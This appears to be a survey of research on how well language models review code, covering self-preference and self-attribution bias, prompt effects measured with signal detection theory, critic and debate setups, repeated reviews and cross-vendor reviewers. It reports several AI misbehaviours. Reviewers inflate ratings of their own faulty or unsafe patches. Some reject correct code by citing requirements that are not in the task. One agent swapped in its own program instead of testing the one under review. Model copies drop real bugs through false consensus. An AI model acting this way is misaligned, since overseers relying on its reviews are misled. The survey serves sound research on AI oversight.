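*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested both early explanations, familiarity and self-recognition, on judges that marked answers against a list of criteria. It compared outputs of similar perplexity, using a ratio that exceeds 1 when judges wrongly favour their own. For programming problems, the ratio was still 1.48 among the most familiar (lowest-perplexity) outputs, and it reached 1.88 for outputs that the judges recognised as their own. Familiarity therefore does not fully explain the bias, and recognition, or something associated with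 it, also matters.

Judges can favour their own output without being told who wrote it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, hiding the models' identities removed only about 8% of the bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged sets of story constraints that they had selected from a common list, so the wording could not reveal who had chosen each set. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had made the selection. Labels that attributed a set to the judge or to another model then raised or lowered its score, regardless of who had chosen it. Attribution alone can therefore bias a judge, although Zhao and colleagues found little sign of this in code. A model that reviews its work in the same conversation may be more susceptible to this effect, which is called self-attribution bias in that setting.

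### Favouritism and missed defects

Preferring one of two answers is different from missing a defect in a single change. Suppose a judge compares the invoice function that uses UTC with a version that uses the customer's time zone. The difference draws attention to the time zone, so the judge may notice the words "for the customer" in the requirement. A reviewer that sees only the UTC version doesn't get that hint. It can approve the function without favouring the function's author, because it interprets the requirement the same way the author did.

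Low self-preference is not evidence that a reviewing model is independent of the model that wrote the code. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained a Llama model and a Qwen model on the same data, and both became less partial to their own answers. The researchers had expected this because common training may make the models' answers and judgments more alike. If one model wrote code and the other reviewed it, that similarity would increase the risk of a shared blind spot.

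GPT-4-turbo's results in the study by Crupi and colleagues suggest that knowledge matters more than favouritism. The model accepted half of the faulty Java functions, most of which other models had written. If it had overrated its own code only as much as it overrated other models' code, its coefficient would have fallen from 0.41 to 0.26, which is still a large error.

Crupi and colleagues took functions that GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had both correctly accepted and used a tool to plant a defect in each. Both judges rejected at least 88% of the altered functions. Part of this success came from a tendency to reject any altered code, since GPT-4-turbo also rejected 21% of the Java functions and 36% of the Python functions after harmless rewrites. Even so, GPT-4-turbo was much better at detecting defects planted in code it had judged correctly than mistakes that models had made on their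 own.

The researchers also examined a sample of faulty functions that the eight judges had accepted. In 37% of cases, the judge missed incorrect behaviour, such as the absence of a check that the description explicitly required. In 32%, it lacked information about other code that the function needed to use, and in 27%, the description was ambiguous. A more impartial judge would still have lacked that information and a clear description.

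## Experiments that keep the model and change the session, the prompt or the number of reviews

A team that uses one model to write and review code can still change whether the review happens in the conversation where the model wrote the code, what the prompt asks for, and how many times the review runs. Experiments on each of these help separate bugs missed because of how the review was set up from bugs missed because of the model.

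### Rating a patch in the conversation that produced it

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write patches, or sets of code edits, and then rate them. The tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real GitHub issues with tests that show whether a patch works. The researchers chose issues that a weaker Llama model had failed to fix. Each model rated the correctness of its patches in three settings:

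- in the same response in which it wrote the patch;
- in a later turn, with the patch visible as the model's own earlier message;
- in a new conversation, where the user's message contained the patch.

The researchers used the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patch that passes the tests gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen one that fails, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

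When OpenAI's GPT-5 rated its own patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in a later turn of the conversation that produced them and 0.89 in the same response. GPT-5 therefore put about 1% of pairs in the wrong order in a new conversation, 8% in a later turn and 11% in the same response.

The AUROC changed because GPT-5's ratings of faulty patches rose more than its ratings of working ones. An equal rise would have left it unchanged, since the AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings. The higher ratings show self-attribution bias, a model's tendency to rate the same work more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own earlier turn. All ten models that Khullar and colleagues tested showed the bias, though not in every task.

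In a second experiment, on security, the researchers planted comments in the code, supposedly from its maintainers, that encouraged unsafe practices, such as leaving the code open to database attacks. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed this advice, then asked the model to rate each patch's risk and decide whether to approve it. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the patch appeared as its own work.

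Telling the model who had written the patch made little difference to its risk ratings. In new conversations, the average ratings usually differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or no author. The bias depends on where the patch appears in the conversation and, for code correctness, on whether the model really wrote it. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the two formats that made them look like its own output, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. A team that tests its reviewer on a fixed set of other authors' patches could easily miss this bias.

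Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated the security risk of patches, and found no consistent change in the bias.

GPT-5 could recognise nearly all of its faulty patches in a new conversation (AUROC 0.99), even though it had failed to avoid the faults while writing. Reviewers perform far worse on most other benchmarks, so these faults were probably easy to spot. The experiment is good evidence that a conversation can keep a model from noticing faults it is able to detect, but it does not show much about what a new session would miss in harder cases. It also did not test long sessions in which an agent edits and debugs over many turns.

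### Errors that a model corrects only in other people's text

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, compared how models respond to an error in the user's message and to the same error at the start of their own answer. The errors ranged from a wrong result for a trivial sum to a faulty step in a long mathematical solution. Tsui then checked whether the model still reached the correct final answer, and defined the self-correction blind spot as

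blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own answer / accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

If a model recovers from 60% of the errors in the user's message but only 21% of the same errors in its own answer, its blind spot is 65%. The average across 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. This blind spot covers errors that the model can detect elsewhere, unlike a blind spot in the usual sense.

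Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89% on average. Reasoning models had small or negative blind spots. Tsui attributes the difference to training data, because ordinary instruction data contain almost no examples of self-correction, while data generated by reasoning models contain many. Reasoning may help a model revise an answer it is still working on without making it impartial about a patch it has already finished, which would reconcile this result with Khullar and colleagues' finding.

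Tsui also tested errors that models had made in mathematics and factual questions and had left uncorrected. When these errors were presented as somebody else's text, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, and changing the session would not supply it.

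In a fresh session, the code no longer appears as the model's own output and the author's plan and diagnosis are gone, but the weights are the same. A fresh session therefore helps a lot with faults that the model can easily recognise, but only a little with those it does not understand. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with planted errors in code, documents and scripts. A review in a fresh session beat a second pass in the original session, but was not significantly better than a single review in the original session.

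### A stricter threshold or better discrimination

If a new prompt makes a reviewer report more defects, the reviewer may have become better at distinguishing faulty code from sound code, or it may just be more likely to flag any code. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that these two explanations have opposite implications for design, and that an accuracy score cannot show which one is right.

Signal detection theory can. It treats the reviewer as forming an impression of how faulty each change looks and flagging every change above some threshold. The impressions of sound and faulty changes form two overlapping bell curves. If the curves have the same width, two formulas given in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) apply:

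d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the share of faulty changes that the reviewer flags, F is the share of sound changes it flags, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the curves for faulty and sound changes, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold for flagging a change, and a lower value means the reviewer flags changes more readily.

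Suppose a reviewer flags 30% of faulty changes and 5% of sound ones. When told to be harsher, it flags 60% of faulty changes and 19% of sound ones. The third row shows a reviewer that has instead become better at telling faulty changes from sound ones.

| Reviewer | Faulty changes flagged | Sound changes flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 30% | 5% | −0.52 + 1.64 = 1.12 | 1.08 |
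| Harsher prompt | 60% | 19% | 0.25 + 0.88 = 1.13 | 0.31 |
| Better discrimination | 60% | 5% | 0.25 + 1.64 = 1.90 | 0.70 |

The harsher prompt doubles the number of faults found, but d′ hardly changes. In 1,000 changes, 100 of them faulty, the reviewer catches 30 more faults but raises 126 more false alarms, so its precision falls from 40% to 26%. That may be worthwhile where missing a fault has serious consequences. But if the model can't tell a fault from sound code, the harsher reviewer flags it only 19% of the time, the same rate as for sound code, and its complaint will probably be about something else.

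Evidence from another task suggests that changing a prompt can affect mainly the threshold. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested manipulations meant to make models more or less likely to label a text as AI-written. The threshold moved reliably in all 14 comparisons where it had room to move, while d′ changed reliably in only three of them.

The two curves may also differ in width, and then a change of threshold alone can alter d′. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) notes that the area under the curve does not depend on assumptions such as equal width, so it is the safer measure when the reviewer gives graded ratings instead of a yes or no.

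### Prompts that ask for explanations and fixes

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether short Python functions met their written requirements. Each requirement came with one version labelled correct and one with a defect. The simplest prompt asked only for a yes or no, the second also asked for an explanation, and the third asked the model to explain any rejection and fix the code.

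Changing the prompt affected GPT-4o most. On the MBPP benchmark, it rejected 35.9% of the functions labelled correct when asked only for a verdict, 74.1% when also asked to explain, and 87.9% when asked to explain and fix. The share of faulty functions it accepted fell from 3.7% to almost zero. Jin and Chen call this tendency to reject correct code "overcorrection". They classified 4,190 explanations for such rejections and found that 48% alleged a logic error, often without giving an input that would reveal it, and 14% relied on a requirement that was not in the task.

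Computing d′ from the published rates shows whether the longest prompt also improved discrimination. The arrows run from the verdict-only prompt to the one that asks for an explanation and a fix.

| Model and benchmark | Faulty functions rejected | "Correct" functions rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, HumanEval | 91.5% → 94.5% | 25.6% → 34.1% | 2.0 → 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, MBPP | 89.7% → 92.3% | 34.7% → 39.6% | 1.7 → 1.7 |
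| Gemini 2.0 Flash, QuixBugs | 77.5% → 82.5% | 25.0% → 32.5% | 1.4 → 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, MBPP | 93.4% → 94.6% | 58.5% → 62.3% | 1.3 → 1.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.1, MBPP | 94.8% → 95.7% | 60.9% → 74.3% | 1.3 → 1.1 |

In the Gemini and Claude rows, the longer prompt lowered the threshold and left discrimination unchanged. Mistral's discrimination got worse. Claude's d′ rose slightly on the other two benchmarks, but the model caught only three more faulty functions on one and one more on the other.

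Many of the rejections were correct. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the experiment with six newer models from different vendors, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, and also checked the benchmark. The released MBPP tests defined their checks but never ran them. The 533 MBPP pairs also covered only 91 distinct requirements, so one wrong label could count against a reviewer several times. Farrag produced "audited" labels by removing programs whose labels disagreed with stronger tests. Further inputs then exposed defects in 79 programs that had passed this audit, and Farrag corrected the labels again.

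| Models and labels | "Correct" programs rejected, verdict only | "Correct" programs rejected, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's models, final labels | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The last two rows also include Java programs. With either prompt, the newer models accepted about 1% of faulty programs on the final labels, and d′ was roughly 4. Overcorrection therefore persists, but it is much smaller than in the original figures. The final labels may somewhat overstate the reviewers' accuracy, because Farrag searched for hidden defects mainly in programs that at least one reviewer had rejected.

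Asking for a fix also has benefits over asking for a verdict alone. When Farrag's reviewers correctly rejected a faulty program, 93.1% of their fixes passed the tests. But when they rejected programs with no known defect, 28.9% of their fixes failed the tests or did not run, so an author model that accepted these fixes automatically would introduce regressions.

Farrag also gave the reviewers the results of running the examples in each requirement. On the audited labels, false rejections fell by 1.5 percentage points and false acceptances by 0.5 points. A stricter or looser threshold for accepting code would have reduced one and increased the other, so the reviewers had become slightly better at telling correct code from incorrect code. On the final labels, however, false rejections fell by only 0.4 points, which could be due to chance.

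Both experiments are poor tests of blind spots. The models reviewed short functions with planted defects, and Farrag's models caught about 99% of them even with the simplest prompt. That left too few misses to learn much about systematic ones by changing the prompt.

### Critics and debate between copies of one model

An adversarial review prompt tells the reviewer to assume that the code is faulty and to look for reasons to reject it. This can lead to harmful changes if the code is correct. Farrag cites Mao and colleagues (2026), who found that agents damaged work already verified as correct when told that it was faulty.

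One possible remedy is to have a model criticize the review as well as the code. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) tested this with copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A reviewer copy examines the code, and a critic copy checks whether each reported bug is real and whether the reviewer missed any. The two exchange comments until they agree, and the copy that wrote the code edits it only after that. The paper compared this arrangement with simpler ones and with MARS, in which three reviewers work separately and another agent combines their verdicts.

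They measured the share of 105 LiveCodeBench programming problems that the author copy solved after review, and how well the review comments matched those of human reviewers on 100 real pull requests. The second measure was an F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R) and is high only if both are high.

| Arrangement | Problems solved | F1 of the review |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 77% | – |
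| Author critiques its own code | 77% | – |
| One reviewer | 77% | 0.495 |
| Two separate reviewers | 75% | 0.503 |
| MARS | 82% | 0.501 |
| Reviewer and critic | 87% | 0.457 |
| Reviewer and critic who must ground disagreements in code | – | 0.533 |

Adding one or two reviewers of the same model did not raise the share of problems solved. With both a reviewer and a critic, the author solved about ten more problems than it did without review. Disagreement may not fully explain the gain, because this arrangement lets the author revise repeatedly, while the versions with one or two reviewers allow only one revision.

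On real pull requests, the same arrangement initially gave the worst reviews. In one case, the reviewer approved a change and the critic raised a concern about a real bug. The reviewer answered confidently without citing any code, the critic conceded, and the bug disappeared from the report. In another case, the critic endorsed the reviewer's speculative complaints and added one of its own. Qiu and Gill call this false consensus because the copies agree without enough evidence.

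Qiu and Gill then required the critic either to cite code that contradicted a complaint or to state that it had only a general concern. The reviewer had to answer a general concern with code that confirmed or refuted the bug. This raised F1 from 0.457 to 0.533. Because F1 penalises both missed issues and unfounded ones, the increase is some evidence that a prompt can help a model tell real issues from unfounded ones. But they rewrote the prompt after studying failures on this benchmark and evaluated it on the same 100 pull requests, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

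The critic also helped on SWE-bench, where the share of 500 issues solved rose from 71.6% without review to 75.2%, using about 4.5 times as many tokens. In one task, the author had to fix a plotting library that lost its label settings. The reviewer at first made the same mistake as other arrangements, restoring the settings after the program had erased them. The critic immediately identified the erasure itself as the problem, so a fault that one copy misses is not always a blind spot of the model. In another task, the reviewer raised the case of a user calling a certain function separately. The critic did not object that this was beyond the request, and the author's unnecessary changes made the patch fail.

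### Repeated reviews and votes

A team that runs the same review several times can act on everything any run reports, or only on what a majority of runs report. The table shows both policies for five runs. The first and third rows use the two faults in the invoice function, and the other percentages are hypothetical.

| Report | Share of single runs that make it | Reported by at least one of five | Reported by at least three of five |
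|---|---|---|---|
| Real: `>=` typed instead of `>` | 80% | over 99.9% | 94% |
| Real: a missing check in another file | 30% | 83% | 16% |
| Real: the wrong time zone | 2% | 10% | under 0.1% |
| False: a passing misreading of the code | 20% | 67% | 6% |
| False: a misconception about a library | 90% | over 99.9% | 99% |

Pooling the reports from all five runs usually catches the missing check but also keeps occasional misreadings, while a majority vote usually discards both. Neither method helps much with systematic errors. All five runs usually miss the wrong time zone, and a majority repeat the misconception about the library, so the vote keeps it.

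Telling the voters to be sceptical may not solve this. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents, including dedicated adversarial reviewers, all agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a security flaw. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

*SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured the gain from repeating a review, using 1,000 pull requests from twelve Python projects. Human reviewers had requested about 950 substantive changes across half of the pull requests, and the other half had no known problems. The researchers ran a review tool with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash up to ten times on each pull request, then had the model merge the reports and discard suggestions it classified as wrong.

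| Reviews per pull request | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One run of Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.9% | 15.3% |
| Ten merged runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.4% | 21.9% |
| One run of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 19.4% |

Merging ten runs more than doubled recall. The recall and F1 figures imply a precision of about 17%, the same as for a single run, so the number of unmatched suggestions roughly doubled too. Most of the benefit came from the first five runs. Five merged runs of Flash achieved an F1 of 20.5%, slightly better than one run of Pro and about a third cheaper.

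The gain shows that many single-run misses were due to chance. When Zeng and colleagues ran one model five times, only 27 of the requested changes were found in every run. But if each run had an independent 13.9% chance of finding each issue, ten runs would together find 78% of the issues, whereas the merged report contained 30%. Part of the shortfall may come from the merging step, which can discard valid findings, and the rest from issues that the model seldom or never notices.

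Not all of those unnoticed issues are defects. About two-thirds of the requested changes concerned structure, documentation or other maintenance matters, on which reasonable reviewers differ. The code was also written by people, and repeated reviews would probably recover a smaller share of the defects in code that the same model had written and already checked.

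## Experiments that give the review to a different model

A reviewer from another vendor has different weights from the author model, but it may also be better or worse at finding faults. If switching reviewers improves the code, the cause could be independence, capability or both.

An early study of code repair suggested that the repairing model's capability matters. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Olausson and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama repair programs. Models gained only a little from repairing their own programs because they gave themselves poor feedback. Gains were largest when a stronger model repaired a weaker model's drafts, and human debugging helped much more than a model's own feedback.

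### Claude and GPT in every pairing

Xiang and colleagues used 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems. Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each drafted a solution to every problem, then reviewed both models' drafts. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run any code. It had to return a complete program, which could be the unchanged draft. Hidden tests showed which drafts and final programs were correct.

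| Author | Reviewer | Correct drafts | Correct after review | Faulty drafts fixed | Sound drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | Claude | 83 (71.6%) | 104 (89.7%) | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT | GPT | 83 (71.6%) | 98 (84.5%) | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude | Claude | 106 (91.4%) | 106 (91.4%) | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude | GPT | 106 (91.4%) | 96 (82.8%) | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

The researchers recommend having Claude review GPT's code and submitting Claude's code without review. The pass rates support this advice for these two models, but they don't separate the drafts each reviewer fixed from the drafts it broke. GPT fixed as many of Claude's ten faulty drafts as Claude did. It lowered the pass rate because it also broke thirteen working drafts, while Claude broke three. Ten faulty drafts are too few to show which model is better at finding Claude's mistakes.

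GPT repaired 21 of its own 33 faulty drafts, so most of its mistakes were not blind spots. Claude repaired 26, including at least five that GPT had failed to fix. Both reviewers improved GPT's drafts by a statistically significant amount, but the evidence that Claude improved them more is weaker. Six more programs were correct after Claude's review than after GPT's. In a paired test, that difference would be significant at the usual 0.05 level only if Claude's review had succeeded on every problem where GPT's did.

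Some of the fixes also had nothing to do with programming errors. In one case, Claude only removed the formatting marks around GPT's program. The marks had stopped the test system from reading the program, and a simple script could have removed them. Xiang and colleagues inspected examples instead of classifying every fix, so the number of such cases is unknown.

Each model reviewed both sets of drafts, so the experiment can roughly separate capability from independence. The next table combines the two pairings of different models in one column and the two self-review pairings in the other. Each model appears once as author and once as reviewer in each column, so a general difference in skill should largely cancel out.

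| | Different models | Same model |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts fixed | 29 of 43 | 24 of 43 |
| Sound drafts broken | 18 of 189 | 9 of 189 |
| Correct final programs | 200 of 232 | 204 of 232 |

Different models fixed slightly more faulty drafts than the model that wrote them did, as one would expect if a model has some of the same blind spots when reviewing as when writing. But they also broke twice as many sound drafts, which more than cancelled the benefit. The difference of five fixes could easily be due to chance, since each model reviewed each draft only once.

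Using a better author also cost less than adding a reviewer. Claude alone solved 106 problems at an average of $0.23 each, while GPT with Claude as reviewer solved 104 at $0.44 each. For a team that must use GPT as the author, each additional correct program cost about $0.95 with GPT as reviewer and $1.40 with Claude.

### How reviewers break sound programs

The prompt made regressions likely because it asked for a final program without first asking whether the draft needed any change. For one problem, Claude had written a correct program that used a sorted list to find the median of a moving window. GPT replaced the list with a different data structure, and the new program failed. Models also damaged their own work. GPT deleted a check that protected one of its programs in an edge case, and Claude changed how one of its own correct programs counted digits.

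Xiang and colleagues suspect that GPT tends to start over when it is uncertain, while Claude tends to fix one detail and keep the rest. They did not measure how often each model rewrote a draft.

Whether such a review pays depends on the quality of the drafts. Let q be the share of drafts that are faulty, f the share of faulty drafts that the reviewer fixes, and b the share of sound drafts that it breaks. The review increases the number of correct programs only if

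qf > (1 − q)b, or equivalently q > b / (f + b)

When GPT reviewed Claude's drafts, f was 0.30 and b was 0.12, so the review would have helped only if at least 29% of the drafts had been faulty, and 8.6% were. When Claude reviewed GPT's drafts, this break-even point was 7% and 28% of the drafts were faulty, so the review helped. As author models improve, a reviewer that rewrites code must therefore break fewer sound programs to be worth using.

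Letting a reviewer run code does not necessarily prevent this. Farrag had a coding agent judge 300 short programs and allowed it to run them. The agent ran commands in 171 of the reviews, but in 168 of these it first replaced the program under review with its own corrected version and ran only that. It accepted none of the faulty programs but rejected 18% of the correct ones. Running the original programs might have shown that some of its objections were wrong.

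A reviewer can also comment on code without editing it. *Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a critic that follows a coding agent's work and sends it notes about problems. Before the agent receives a note, a separate call to the critic model checks whether the evidence supports it and whether the correction is necessary. Another check decides when the problem has been solved. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the critic and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B as the agent, the share of tasks solved on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, rose by 7.9 percentage points with the two checks and by 2.6 points without them. Compared with weaker agents, stronger agents solved more new tasks after receiving notes but also failed more often at tasks they would otherwise have solved.

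### Two reviews by one model or one review by each of two

A team can keep its current reviewer and add one from another vendor. Song tested this pairing as part of a framework that distinguishes context, temporal, structural and model independence. Temporal independence means the reviewer makes one pass and has no memory of an earlier review. Structural independence means the reviewer is not subordinate to the author and has no reason to defer to it. Song treats access to the original request as a separate variable.

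Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean: ten code modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. The same model then planted five errors in each piece, including wrong facts, contradictions and missing functions. Song compared ten review conditions and had every piece reviewed three times in each, for a total of 900 sessions. Four conditions used Claude and six used GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, with or without the original request. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors by location and shared words.

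| Reviewer | Recall | Precision | F1 | F1 on code only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, fresh session, no request | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% | 40.7% |
| Claude, original conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% | – |
| GPT-5.4, no request | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% | 29.8% |
| GPT-5.4, with request | 38.4% | 28.6% | 32.3% | 37.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no request | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no request | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% | – |
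| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with request | 20.0% | 35.1% | 24.0% | – |

No other model's F1 score differed significantly from Claude's in a fresh session. Gemini 2.5 Flash found fewer errors than Claude and had no clear advantage even over Claude reviewing in the original conversation. Switching models was therefore not enough to improve the review when the new model was weak.

The difference was clearer when two reviews were combined. One fresh-session review by Claude and one review by GPT-5.4, both without the request, together found 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%). Two fresh-session reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%), a statistically significant difference (p = 0.006 after adjustment for related tests).

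Much of this gain probably came from GPT-5.4's higher recall. In the same comparison, GPT-5.4 alone found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together. Song also compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on the 29 pieces where no session failed. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.18). Replacing both Claude reviews with GPT-5.4 reviews would have provided most of the benefit.

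The two models' misses were also correlated. GPT-5.4 found 63% of the errors that Claude found (35 of 56), but only 31% of those that Claude missed (29 of 94). Both missed 65 errors, compared with about 54 expected if their misses were independent. The correlation (φ) was about 0.31, close to the 0.34 that *SynthAVE* reports for judges from different families. An additional review by Gemini 2.5 Pro found only two more errors.

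### How much the findings overlap

Song measures overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of errors found in both reviews divided by the number found in at least one. Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common, so the overlap is 35/85, or 41%. The next table gives averages over many pairs of sessions.

| Pair of reviews | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Claude and Claude, both in fresh sessions | 52.2% |
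| Claude in a fresh session and in the original conversation | 59.9% |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 | 59.3% |
| Claude in a fresh session and GPT-5.4 | 46.1% |
| Claude in a fresh session and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% |

Changing the model changed which errors were found, while moving Claude to a new session made no noticeable difference. This fits the view that a model's blind spots come mostly from its weights. However, a reviewer with low overlap is not necessarily useful. If one reviewer finds 30 errors and a weaker one finds 15 of those, their overlap is 50%, but the weaker one finds nothing new. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest overlap with Claude partly because it found the fewest errors.

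The results for code differ from the overall results. On the ten code modules, Claude in a fresh session had the highest F1 score, 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4 with the request. GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the planted errors in code (40.0% against 36.7%), but more of its findings did not match a planted error. On the tutorials, all six conditions with another model scored higher than all four with Claude. Song did not test these differences for significance or report separate results for mixed pairs on code. The overall gain from mixing could therefore come mainly from the 20 pieces that were not code.

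The lower precision on code is also hard to interpret. Song counted every finding that did not match a planted error as a false alarm, even if it described a real defect that Claude had introduced while writing the code. An independent reviewer should be best at finding these natural defects.

Differences in training can also cause false alarms. Song used keywords to classify 1,995 unmatched findings by the other vendors' models and attributed 187 of them to the reviewer's training data. In 136 of these, the reviewer claimed that a tool or feature did not exist. A reviewer with older training data may similarly reject a correct call to a new library function.

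### Excluded sessions and planted errors

Before the final analysis, Song audited the records and removed fourteen failed sessions by other models and one complete run of Claude reviewing in the original conversation. The failed sessions had originally counted as reviews that found nothing. In the Claude run, 92% of the descriptions of findings appeared word for word in the script that created the results files, so Song could not confirm that they were genuine model output. Removing that run raised the F1 score for reviews in the original conversation from 24.5% to 27.1%, which left the fresh session only 1.5 points ahead.

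The remaining Claude records are also uncertain, because no raw model output survives for them. The main comparison may also underrate Claude, because 20 of Claude's 30 fresh-session reviews were in English, while the matching program searched for words from Korean descriptions of the errors. However, the comparison used Claude's best run, which had 56 matched errors compared with 37 and 29 in the other two. Across all combinations of runs, every mixed pair found more of the errors (44.7% to 56.7%) than any pair of Claude reviews (30.0% to 42.7%).

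A more basic problem is that Claude planted the errors. A model can plant only errors it can recognize, so planted errors are unlikely to be its blind spots. Claude might still miss a planted error on a later reading, but the experiment doesn't measure how often Claude misses the mistakes it makes naturally. The experiment may therefore understate the value of a reviewer from another vendor.

Planted errors can also be easier for reviewers in general to find. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested twelve models from four providers on circuit designs written in the hardware language Verilog. On the same 42 designs, the reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) but 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). Qwen models had made the real bugs while writing the designs, whereas each planted bug was a single small change to correct code. None of the reviewers was a Qwen model, so the difference does not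 come from models reviewing their own work. Mahmud suggests that the real bugs were harder to see because the surrounding code looked right. Most reviewers found less than a third of Song's planted errors, so those were probably subtler than Mahmud's.

The experiment by Xiang and colleagues avoids this problem because the models reviewed mistakes they had actually made. But it used contest problems, which have exact requirements and did not require the reviewer to understand any surrounding code. Neither experiment therefore measures how well each model reviews natural defects in a real software project.

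### Checking answers within and across families

An experiment with two models, or with one author, cannot show whether the pattern holds for other models. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* compares many more pairings, though none of its nine sets of tasks involves code. In its main comparison, 21 models from the Llama, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek families judged their own answers and those of related models and models from other families. The tasks included mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions.

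The paper measures the benefit of checking as

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

This is approximately the improvement a user would get if the solver kept trying until the checker accepted an answer. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If half of the solver's answers are correct, 75% of the accepted answers will be correct, a gain of 25 points. If 90% of the solver's answers are correct, 96.4% of the accepted answers will be correct, a gain of 6.4 points.

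The models gained least when they checked their own answers, more when another model from the same family checked them, and most when a model from a different family did. Models that solved more problems also accepted more of the wrong answers from their own family, including their own, but slightly fewer of those from other families. In a smaller experiment with twelve models, checkers accepted more wrong answers when the solver's solutions resembled their own.

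The researchers infer that models are biased towards reasoning like their own. Two other factors could explain part of the pattern. A strong model has less to gain from checking its own answers because more of them are already correct, whereas the other families include weaker solvers with more errors to remove. A strong model's errors also tend to be on harder problems, where answers are harder to judge.

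Strong models may also have corrected their easy errors while solving, before the formal check. The researchers searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of the Qwen3 answers and 73% of the DeepSeek answers, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama and Qwen2.5. If so, a second check by the same model would find fewer errors even without bias. To isolate the effect of independence, an experiment would have to give the same solver's answers to equally capable checkers from different families.

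The paper also compares Qwen models before and after training in reasoning. After this training, the models accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from checking themselves, but they became better at checking answers from other model families. A single score for reviewing ability would hide this difference.

Checking also helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with factual questions, where judging an answer requires much the same knowledge as giving it. Code defects can resemble either kind of problem. A reviewer can find an arithmetic slip by working through an example, but a reviewer who doesn't know how a library behaves is unlikely to notice that the code misuses it.

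### Capability and independence in newer models

Vendors have since replaced the models in the experiments by Xiang and colleagues and by Song. More recent studies suggest that a reviewer's capability often matters more than whether it comes from another vendor.

Mei and colleagues kept the agent the same and changed the critic, which was the agent's own model, a Claude model or a GPT model. They tested four agents on up to three sets of long programming tasks. The agent solved more tasks with a critic than without one in 32 of 33 combinations of agent, task set and critic.

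Qwen3.8-27B and a DeepSeek model each solved 6.2 percentage points more of the tasks in DeepSWE, a set of original engineering problems, when they criticised their own work. This gain was at least as large as the gain with Claude as the critic. A critic with the same weights has no knowledge that the agent lacks, so the researchers attribute the gains to timely reviews and follow-up, which help an agent use the knowledge it already has. However, the comparison did not correct for the critic's extra computing, and the results varied by a few points between runs.

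Self-criticism helped much less when the agent was weak. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, could solve tasks in only two of the task sets. On those, it gained at most 2.7 points from its own criticism and at least 12.4 from GPT's. Mei and colleagues suggest that its criticism had the same blind spots as its work. But GPT was also far more capable, so it would probably have helped even if it had tended to make the same kinds of errors as the agent.

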